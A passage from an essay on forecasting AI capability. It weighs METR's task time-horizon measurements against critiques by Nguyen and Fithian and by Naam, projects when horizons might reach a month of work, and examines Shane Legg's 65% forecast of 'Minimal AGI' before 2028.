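Familiarity with the work makes a larger difference than skill. When Kwa and colleagues used tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results matched the contractors' times. If the same ratio applies to the newest tasks, a 40-hour horizon equals about two to eight hours of work for someone who already knows the project. METR accepts this and advises readers to think of a new employee or a freelancer. That describes the yardstick reasonably well, but an employer deciding whether to replace an experienced worker needs to know how long the tasks would take that worker.

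Nguyen and Fithian question whether the time a task takes a human measures its difficulty for a machine. They analysed the results of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. For tasks longer than 30 minutes, the relation between human time and difficulty was close to what METR assumes, which gives some support to projections from today's horizons. Few tasks were long enough to test the relation at the length of a working week.

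### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while someone works on the task, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Models improved at a similar rate on both, however, so in 2025 it seemed that they were worse at messy work but improving at it about as fast.

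Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon for that work at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons projected from METR's results for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from METR's trend.

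One weakness of the comparison is that Naam got the METR-style horizons for these models by converting from Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. His article also mentions the objections that Anthropic's models may be well ahead of the two companies' models and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But a great many of the tasks would have to be impossible to explain a factor of 30.

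The dispute matters for the date mainly because of the growth rate. The table shows when the horizon would reach a month of work under different assumptions, counting from November 2026:

| Present horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| 8 hours at 80% success (a fifth of 40) | March 2028 | May 2029 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success (OpenAI's internal work) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |

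If internal work improved as fast as METR's tasks, a horizon 30 times shorter would delay the date by only about a year and a half. If it improves much more slowly, as Naam believes, the delay could be many years. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to show which is right.

METR's newest tasks include some that no program can score. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was "clearly below". Models are improving at this kind of work too, but METR can't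 yet turn the improvement into a doubling time because it has so few tasks and no human times to compare them with.

### Legg's forecast of "Minimal AGI"

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote its framework, forecasts the arrival of "Minimal AGI", which he defines as an AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks that people can typically do. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of it before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

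A typical person is a much lower bar than Hendrycks and colleagues' educated adult or METR's software engineers. Current models easily exceed most people at mathematics and programming. But if a definition covers everything people can typically do, a model's weakest ability determines whether it qualifies. Almost anyone can start a new job and remember after a month what their colleagues taught them in the first week. GPT-5 scored 0 on this sort of learning.

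Legg's estimate therefore implies considerable confidence that no important ability will be missing. If Minimal AGI required ten abilities, and progress on each were independent, a 65% chance of having all ten by the deadline would require about a 96% chance for each. The abilities surely aren't independent, since a better training method could improve several at once, so the chance required for each is lower.

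The forecast also has a source older than any of these measurements. Legg told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he formed his expectations in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He was persuaded by the argument that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both keep growing exponentially for decades.
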